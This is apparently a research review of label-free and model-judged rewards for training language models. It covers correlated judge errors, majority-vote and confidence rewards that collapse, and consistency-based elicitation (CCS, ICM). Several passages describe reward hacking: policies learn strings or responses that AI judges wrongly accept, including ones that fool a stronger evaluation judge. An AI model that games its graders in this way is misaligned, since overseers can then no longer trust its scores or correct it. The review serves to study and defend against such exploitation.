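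Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves the judge with fewer signs of error. Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, so their result does not show that a judge's accuracy falls this far during a single training run.

Using a stronger judge has limits as a remedy. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy, averaged over right and wrong solutions, levelled off at about 65% even as they became better at solving problems themselves. Bai and colleagues had hoped that AI could supervise other AI systems, provided the supervisor stayed aligned and its abilities kept pace with those of the system it supervised.

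### Why adding judges helps less than expected

If nine judges each do better than chance and make independent mistakes, a majority vote should be much more reliable than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

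Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors went together. For *k* judges with an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

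The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes, but none of the consistently effective methods closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

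The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so the result seems unlikely to be fully explained by ambiguous items on which the models may share a reasonable minority reading. When the judges chose the better of two responses, which is closer to how a reward works, the panel was also worth only 1.99 votes. It was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Kohli did not test the scoring of long, open-ended answers, where the correlation could differ.

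Errors that all the judges share matter most for training, because a policy that produces a response they all wrongly accept gets the full reward.

### Better-trained judges

Training can make a judge more accurate. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3.1-8B to pick the better of two responses. It agreed with the dataset's preferences 52.25% of the time when it answered at once, and 67.75% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over 32 attempts. After training that favoured reasoning that led to the right choice, it reached 73.9%. That training used 61,000 pairs with the preferred response already marked, so the improvement depended on preference labels.

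Judges can also be trained to resist known weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each and labelled it wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on these and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted only 0.1% of the empty replies in the test, and its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%. These replies were not in its training data, so the resistance carried over to new phrases. But the researchers did not train a policy against this judge, which would have tested whether it failed in other ways.

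Gupta and Joshi describe a similar defence that was tested during policy training. Researchers searched for short strings that a judge wrongly accepted, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the defence prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. Another search then found new strings that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Such training makes judges harder to exploit, but it cannot guarantee that no exploitable response remains.

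Policies may still learn to exploit AI judges when the judges used in training reason at length. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size, and policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for the final evaluation. One of the latter reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark, so a high score from a second judge does not prove that training went well.

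### References and tools for the judge

Giving a judge a reference answer to compare with does not reliably stop it from accepting empty replies, since every judge in Zhao and colleagues' table had one. The researchers suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. In support of this explanation, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty replies on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero when the question was hidden. On more general questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see those questions to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

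*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies both ideas to rubrics. Programs check the criteria that have a definite test, and a model judges the rest, seeing only the evidence each criterion requires. For example, if a criterion limits an answer to 200 words, a program can count them, and persuasive wording will not change the count. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that combining fixed rules with a model judge raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%.

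Using programs to check some of the rubric's criteria comes closer to a guarantee than the other remedies, but only for those criteria. It cannot show that the model judges the remaining criteria correctly or that the rubric includes everything that matters.

### Updating the judge during training

A fixed judge may become less able to distinguish between responses as they improve, and a policy trained against it for long enough can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues' self-grading model instead updates the judge along with the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes an extension called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own gradings and trains on the results. The method includes a separate correction for the tendency to prefer long answers.

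Yuan and colleagues' results show that updating a judge can work for a few rounds, but it can also make the judge worse. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts, and it ended up rejecting nearly everything. Having the model grade its own gradings does not remove this risk, because it may repeat its mistakes.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own response. The guarantees therefore do not cover a judge that reads written principles and may misapply them.

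## Rewards from a model's own confidence and majority answers

A developer can also compute rewards from the policy's own outputs, without reference answers, tests, written criteria or a judgement from any model. Some of these rewards measure confidence, which is how much probability the policy puts on particular words as it writes. Others measure agreement, which is how often the policy reaches the same answer over several attempts at a question. Both rely on the assumption that a model is more likely to be right when it is confident or consistent.

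### Formulas for confidence and agreement

At each position in a response, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let p_t be that distribution at position t, y_t the token the model wrote there, and T the number of tokens in the response. He and colleagues compared five rewards:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average over t of KL(U ‖ p_t) |
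| Token entropy | −(average over t of H(p_t)) |
| Trajectory entropy | average over t of log p_t(y_t) |
| Probability | p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × … × p_T(y_T) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common in its group, otherwise 0 |

The entropy H(p_t) measures how unsure the model is about the next token. KL(U ‖ p_t) measures how far p_t is from U, the distribution that gives every token the same probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 and the self-certainty is 0. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17 and the self-certainty rises to 2.08.

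*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as the only reward. Intuitor puts each response's self-certainty into GRPO's advantage formula, so training favours the responses in each group that the model wrote most confidently.

The best-known majority-vote method is test-time reinforcement learning. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on benchmark questions without showing them the answers. The model wrote 64 responses to each question, the most common answer became the label, and 32 of the responses were used for training. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Some of Qwen's improvement may come from test problems in its training data, but Llama-3.1-8B also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science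 questions, the Qwen model got slightly worse.

### How a majority reward sharpens a policy

As with any reward under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy scales each response's probability by e^(reward/β). For a majority reward, that factor is e^(1/β) for responses with the most common answer and 1 for all others. If the most common answer starts with a total probability of p, the best policy therefore gives it

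p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

For p = 0.4 and β = 1, the numerator is 0.4 × 2.718, or about 1.087, so p′ = 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.6) = 0.64. Repeating the calculation from the new policy gives 0.83, and a third round gives 0.93.

The formula does not depend on whether the most common answer is right. Suppose the right answer has 40% of the probability and two wrong answers have 30% each. The formula gives the same result if one of the wrong answers has the 40% instead and the right answer has 30%.

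| Round | Average reward | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 93% | 3% |

The reward rises identically in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward cannot tell them apart.

He and colleagues prove that this process, which they call sharpening, drives the probability of the initial majority answer towards 1. Their theorem assumes that the most common answer among the sampled responses stays the same throughout training, and that every update moves the policy at least some fixed fraction of the way towards the best policy for the current reward. The final policy still writes different responses that lead to the majority answer, in the same proportions as the original model.

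Under the theorem, the remaining probability shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, which is 0.37 for β = 1. The proof shows that this rate holds only if every update reaches its optimum. If each update goes a tenth of the way, the factor is about 0.94. The calculation also measures the KL penalty from the policy at the start of each round. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the majority answer's probability would stop rising at 64% in the example above.

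To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per step. On all four, the majority answer never changed, and its share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% to over 98% within 50 steps. The first assumption is harder to defend in ordinary training, where a vote may have only eight responses and the model trains on many questions at once. An update for one question can then change which answer is most common for another question.

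### Early gains followed by collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or slightly beat training with rewards based on the correct answers on three competition benchmarks. With further training, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

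Changing the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty or number of responses affected when the decline began, but nearly all runs eventually declined. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in different ways:

- With majority vote and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly.
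- With the probability reward, responses became too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has one of 0.00003.
- With the two entropy rewards, the model repeated itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, its next word is easy to predict, so repetition raises the average confidence.

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained the model with the trajectory-entropy reward separately on each of 25 problems. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong.

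Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, even though their accuracy on a single try stayed level or rose.

### Weaker models and computer programs

A model that rarely finds the right answer cannot supply a good majority. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, compared models of different sizes in the same training set-up. The table gives their accuracy on MATH-500:

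| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.4% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |

The smallest model often wrote no correct response, so training rewarded wrong answers until the model collapsed. Harder training questions made this worse. But a low starting score doesn't always predict failure. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began at 3.8% and improved greatly, probably because it was better at mathematics than that score suggested. It could already solve 55% of the problems in a school arithmetic set.

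Roy and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting with easy questions and ignoring any question on which no two responses agreed. The smallest model then reached 32.8%, almost as high as when it was trained with correct answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also found that success depends on earlier training. In its main comparison, only models specialised in mathematics improved with majority votes. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Llama-3.2-3B began to benefit from majority votes after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and benefited more if it had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not have this effect.

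Voting is harder to apply to programs, because two correct programs can look completely different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested only confidence rewards, on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. With the token-entropy reward, accuracy on a programming benchmark peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps and then declined. Training on real test results gave 15.4% after 100 steps. With the self-certainty reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

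In all four versions, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. Training on test results left it at about 5,300. The models had mostly stopped reasoning before they answered. They also became more confident in both right and wrong programs, so confidence became a worse guide to correctness.

Jin and colleagues also tried confidence rewards as a first stage before training on test results. Switching after 50 steps of self-certainty training gave 15.1% accuracy, about the same as training on test results from the start. Switching after 105 steps gave 12.0%.

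### Why wrong labels can give mostly right rewards

Rewards based on majority votes can be correct far more often than the majority labels themselves. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one test-time training run, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong response gets the correct reward of 0 whenever it differs from the majority label, even if that label is also wrong.

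Suppose the majority answer is wrong and has a share *m* of the responses, while the right answer has a share *c*. The vote wrongly rewards the first group and wrongly rejects the second, but gives every other response the correct reward of 0. The share of correct rewards is therefore

1 − m − c

Mistakes do much less harm when they are scattered than when many responses share the same one. If 16 responses include 3 with the same wrong answer, 2 with the right one and 11 with different wrong answers, the label is wrong, but 11 of the 16 rewards are correct because those 11 wrong answers don't match the label and go unrewarded. In the earlier example of a misleading vote, 18 of 32 responses shared a wrong answer and 10 were right, so only 4 rewards were correct.

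*TR-ICRL* (2026) calls this effect the "lucky reward". It found that 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards were correct on AIME 2024, and argues that the method still works on hard questions because many of the negative rewards are correct.

But a high share of correct rewards is weaker evidence than it appears. In the group of 16, the GRPO formula gives each of the 3 majority responses an advantage of +2.08 and each of the other 13 an advantage of −0.48. Training therefore makes only the 3 majority responses more likely, all of which are wrong, and makes the 2 correct responses less likely.

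The effect also disappears as the policy sharpens. In the example where a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 30%, raising the reward through training reduces the share of correct rewards from 30% to 18%, 8% and then 3%.

### Why errors can cancel across questions

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that looking at one question at a time misses why majority votes often work. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. That could not have happened if a vote could only strengthen the answer a model already preferred, because training could then never turn a wrong majority into a right one.

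Training adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. A question's gradient is a list of small parameter adjustments that would make its rewarded responses more likely. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on how the model answers its own question, and its wider effect depends on whether other wrong labels change the parameters in the same direction.

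They divide the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority update = (1 − s) × correct update + misdirection

The correct update is the one that reference answers would produce. Shrinkage, *s*, is the fraction of it that is missing from the majority-vote update, and it has much the same effect as a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the part of the majority-vote update at right angles to the correct one, and it changes the policy in ways the correct update would not.

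Let R be the size of the misdirection relative to the correct update. For a batch of B questions, a share ε of which have wrong majorities, Wilson and colleagues show that

R² = ε k² × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_error] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_correct]

Here *k* compares the typical size of one question's error with that of its correct gradient. One value of ρ measures how closely the errors on different questions point the same way, and the other measures this for the correct gradients. The sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the number of questions, as in a random walk, while the sum of correct gradients with a shared direction eventually grows in proportion to that number, so the correct signal outgrows the errors.

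For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, k = 1 and ρ_correct = 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, the misdirection is 29% of the correct update for a batch of 256 questions and 8% for a batch of 4,096. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct gradients, the misdirection is 54% and 50% for the same batch sizes, and no batch size would bring it below 50%.

### Measuring the direction of the errors

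Wilson and colleagues measured these updates in five Qwen and Llama models. They used the cosine between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two correct updates from different sets of questions had a cosine of only 0.842, because each set pulls the model in its own direction. A correct update and a majority-vote update from different sets had a cosine of 0.834, almost as high. Two majority-vote updates had one of 0.831. The corrected estimate divides out this sampling noise:

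0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 0.997

On all five models, the estimated cosine was between about 1.00 and 1.01, and its confidence interval included 1. (The true cosine cannot exceed 1, but an estimate can.) In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

The comparison leaves out questions on which the responses were all right or all wrong, because correct rewards produce no update there. Majority votes still produce one. Adding these questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base raised the misdirection from 43% to 75% of the correct update, although the estimated cosine stayed at 0.985. The extra errors seem to cancel out in a large enough batch.

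The structure of the errors mattered more than how many there were. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, including correct rewards that the researchers deliberately changed:

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
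| Correct rewards, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | Not defined | 0.902 |
| Response length alone | Not defined | −0.415 |

The length rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones, so its errors trained the model to prefer shorter responses on every question. Self-certainty also favours one kind of response on every question, which helps explain why it can shorten or distort a model's writing. Controlling for length raised self-certainty's cosine to between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models, but the cosine stayed between 0.76 and 0.79 on the Llama models.

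Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems not used in training. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The improvement must have come from updates on other questions.

They describe the equivalence as "local", meaning that it holds for the next update from a given policy. Their results do not show that the two kinds of training lead to the same final outcome. After 20 steps on MATH-500, majority-answer accuracy had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes, and to 84.5% with correct answers. Doubling the number of questions per batch did not close the gap. Over the nine steps they measured, the errors built up slightly faster than they would in a random walk.

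### How the two accounts fit together

The accounts mostly describe different conditions. The theorem by He and colleagues covers a single question whose majority answer never changes, and their single-problem runs behaved as the theorem predicts. Wilson and colleagues studied large, varied batches early in training, where updates for other questions can change a question's majority answer.

He and colleagues also saw learning carry over between questions. They trained a model on one problem at a time, using six problems for which the highest-rewarded response was usually wrong. In each case, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. In another run, they chose 32 questions whose initial majority answers were almost all wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on two competition benchmarks.

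Batch size may explain part of the difference. Measurements by Wilson et al. on Qwen3-1.7B-Base imply that the shared signal dominates only in batches much larger than about 127 questions. In tests of dataset size on the same model, He et al. used batches of 32, so errors had less chance to cancel within each update.

Repetition explains the collapse less well. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions. But in He and colleagues' 600-step runs, a model trained on 32 questions did not collapse, although it saw each one 600 times. Models trained on 512 or more questions did collapse, including one that saw each of its 16,384 questions only about once. He and colleagues suggest that small sets teach the model isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was about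 twice as large for the model trained on 512 questions as for the one trained on 32.

Small training sets do not always prevent collapse with other rewards. Jin and colleagues trained on 279 programming problems with confidence rewards, and response length still collapsed, though later than in the main experiment.

The most plausible explanation for long-run collapse is that errors that start out unrelated become shared. A model can always match the majority by giving the same answer to every question, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports a model that converged on a single output in this way after 500 steps. Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only 26 steps, too short to test this explanation. But the gap between reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points during their majority-vote training, while it stayed at 9 or 10 when they trained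 with correct answers.

On this evidence, majority votes can stand in for correct answers if the policy's mistakes on different questions do not push it in the same direction, and if training uses large, varied batches and stops before small shared errors build up. The policy must also produce enough right answers to give a correct signal, and the labels should come from the current policy. Wilson and colleagues tested the original model's majority answers as labels at step 20. These were nearly as accurate as the current policy's, but delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for the current labels.

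### Why the condition is hard to check without labels

Every measurement of whether errors cancel compares the majority-vote update with one based on correct answers, which are what the developer lacks. Taking more votes does not help if the model prefers a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate mistakes caused by a small sample from those caused by the model's actual preference. Suppose there are two possible answers:

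| Responses in the vote | Chance of a right label if the model is right 60% of the time | If it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Taking more votes makes the majority answer more stable, whether that answer is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer with a clear majority therefore looks highly reliable, and that the error generally can't be detected from inside the system. Their training method makes weaker updates when the vote is close, which addresses only the errors caused by sampling.

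*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tracks, for each question, the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leading answer has changed in recent steps. These measures can reveal an unstable label, but an answer that leads by a wide margin and never changes may still be wrong.

To judge how well a model would learn from correct answers, He and colleagues propose training it with majority votes and counting the steps until fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Seven models took between 14 and 195 steps, and those that took longer generally gained more from training on correct answers. Under the paper's own definition, checking whether a reward is correct requires the correct answer, although the paper describes the test as needing none.

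Asking the same question in several wordings can expose answers that depend on the phrasing, but not a consistent misconception. For example, a model might calculate that anyone who tests positive on a 99% accurate medical test has a 99% chance of having the disease. It would repeat this mistake for every disease and every wording, with high confidence and near-unanimous votes, and each wrong label would reinforce it. To discover the mistake, someone has to supply correct answers to at least some of the questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, well-chosen labels for 20% of the questions were enough to prevent collapse.

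## Choosing labels by their consistency with each other

A majority vote among answers to one question can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time, but comparing its answers to different questions sometimes can. The model that misjudged positive medical tests, for example, would contradict itself if it also accepted that most positive results for a rare disease come from healthy people. Since true statements never contradict one another, a developer might recover the knowledge in a model by searching for true-or-false labels that don't contradict one another either. The developer could then use those labels to train the model or a reward model.

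### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads, and ignores what the model writes. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone does not separate the two groups.

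A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would achieve that, so the confidence loss penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25. For 0.9 and 0.2, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04 respectively.

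Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with wrongly answered questions. This cut one model's accuracy when asked directly from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have disrupted the model's answers without leading it to imitate errors.

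Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ changes neither loss, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever of the two possible labelings was more accurate, and choosing it requires correct labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle be used to identify the true group.

### Why arbitrary features pass the same test

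*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the losses do not distinguish truth from other properties either. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − h]² = 0. One of its two probabilities is always 0, so its confidence loss is also 0, and no probe for truth can have a lower total loss.

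Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any pattern of answers, another probe produces that pattern with the same loss, as long as the confidence loss treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be simple or that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends on which features stand out most in the activations.

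Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what probes find in practice, mainly using the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two simpler clustering methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods detected the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

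In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's. With an instruction-tuned model, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The researchers note that a probe could predict Alice's opinion just by checking whether two words in the prompt matched, without representing anyone's belief.

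That explanation fits their next experiment less well. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, but did not include her answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes answered as Alice would about companies but remained accurate on other topics. The simpler methods and the instruction-tuned model mostly gave the correct answers.

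Collin Burns, one of the inventors of CCS, had argued that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each of those sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth.

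### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement, that a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works on text instead of activations. Each example is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and its label is True or False. A set of labelled examples D receives the score

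U(D) = α × [sum over examples of log P(label | claim, all other labelled examples)] − (number of contradictions)

The probabilities come from a pretrained model that reads the other labelled examples in its prompt. The constant α, usually 50, sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. The contradiction rules are simple, such as that A cannot be better than B if B is better than A.

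Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Labelling them False, True, False, True breaks no rule, and each label is easy to predict from the others because all four follow the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The labels False, True, True, False also break no rule, but no familiar concept connects them. Reversing all four labels in the first set breaks no rule either. Unlike CCS, ICM can reject the reversed set, because it uses the meaning of "harmless" that the model has learned.

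Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, favouring those that share a rule with examples already in the set. It may also pick one that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. It gives that example the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
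4. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries every permitted combination for that pair and adopts the best one if this raises U.
5. It keeps the new set if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the set with probability e^(Δ/T).

The repair in step 4 comes before the decision in step 5, so a correct new label can overturn an older wrong one. The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, following a standard search technique called simulated annealing. At first, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept, which helps the search escape a poor starting point. By the thousandth step, that chance is about 2%.

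### Results against human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues labelled between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples per task, fine-tuned Llama models on them and tested the models on new examples. The first task was to judge solutions to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The second was to judge answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The third was to choose the better of two assistant responses from the Alpaca dataset.

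| Task | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (benchmark) | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (benchmark) | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Each Alpaca training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority view of four. ICM therefore came closer to people's shared judgement than training on individual judgements did. On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while human annotators scored 60%.

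They then labeled 5,000 pairs of responses with a variant of ICM, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about as highly, on average, as an assistant trained with the company's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

ICM failed when the target concept was idiosyncratic. The researchers built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing would lead the model to connect poem quality with the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

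*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a later paper by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, suggests that much of the success had a simpler cause. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the model's performance with no examples and its performance with many correctly labelled ones. The examples showed the model what the task was, even though their labels carried no information about the answers. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

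They also found that the TruthfulQA rule gave away some answers, because it required any two answers to a question to share a label if their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the benchmark labels London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all false. A model that knows London is a capital would therefore also label Saint Petersburg correctly, whatever it knew about that city. This makes the TruthfulQA result weaker evidence than the other two.

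ICM was hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. A developer without correct labels would not have known when to stop. The advantage of correct labels also grew with the size of the training set. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points, while the label-free methods they tested gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size.

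### Stress tests

Standard benchmarks favour these methods. They have similar numbers of true and false examples, every example has an answer, and truth is usually the most prominent feature. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that lack each of these properties. They tested CCS, other probes and prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models. Instead of running ICM, they fed predictions back as examples, which takes less compute and which earlier work had found about as accurate.

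#### Features more prominent than truth

In one test, the model had to choose the correct solution from two GSM8K solutions, and the researchers added a feature unrelated to correctness to the prompt. When the prompt included a professor's endorsement of a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

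Naming the wanted concept in the prompt often failed to help. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. The method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), designed to remove distracting features from activations, made no appreciable difference in the professor test.

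#### Training sets that are nearly all correct

A developer looking for rare sabotage will have mostly harmless examples. This should be a problem for CCS because it subtracts the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false.

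On GSM8K, CCS got much worse when all the training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, it did as well as usual or better when they were all incorrect.

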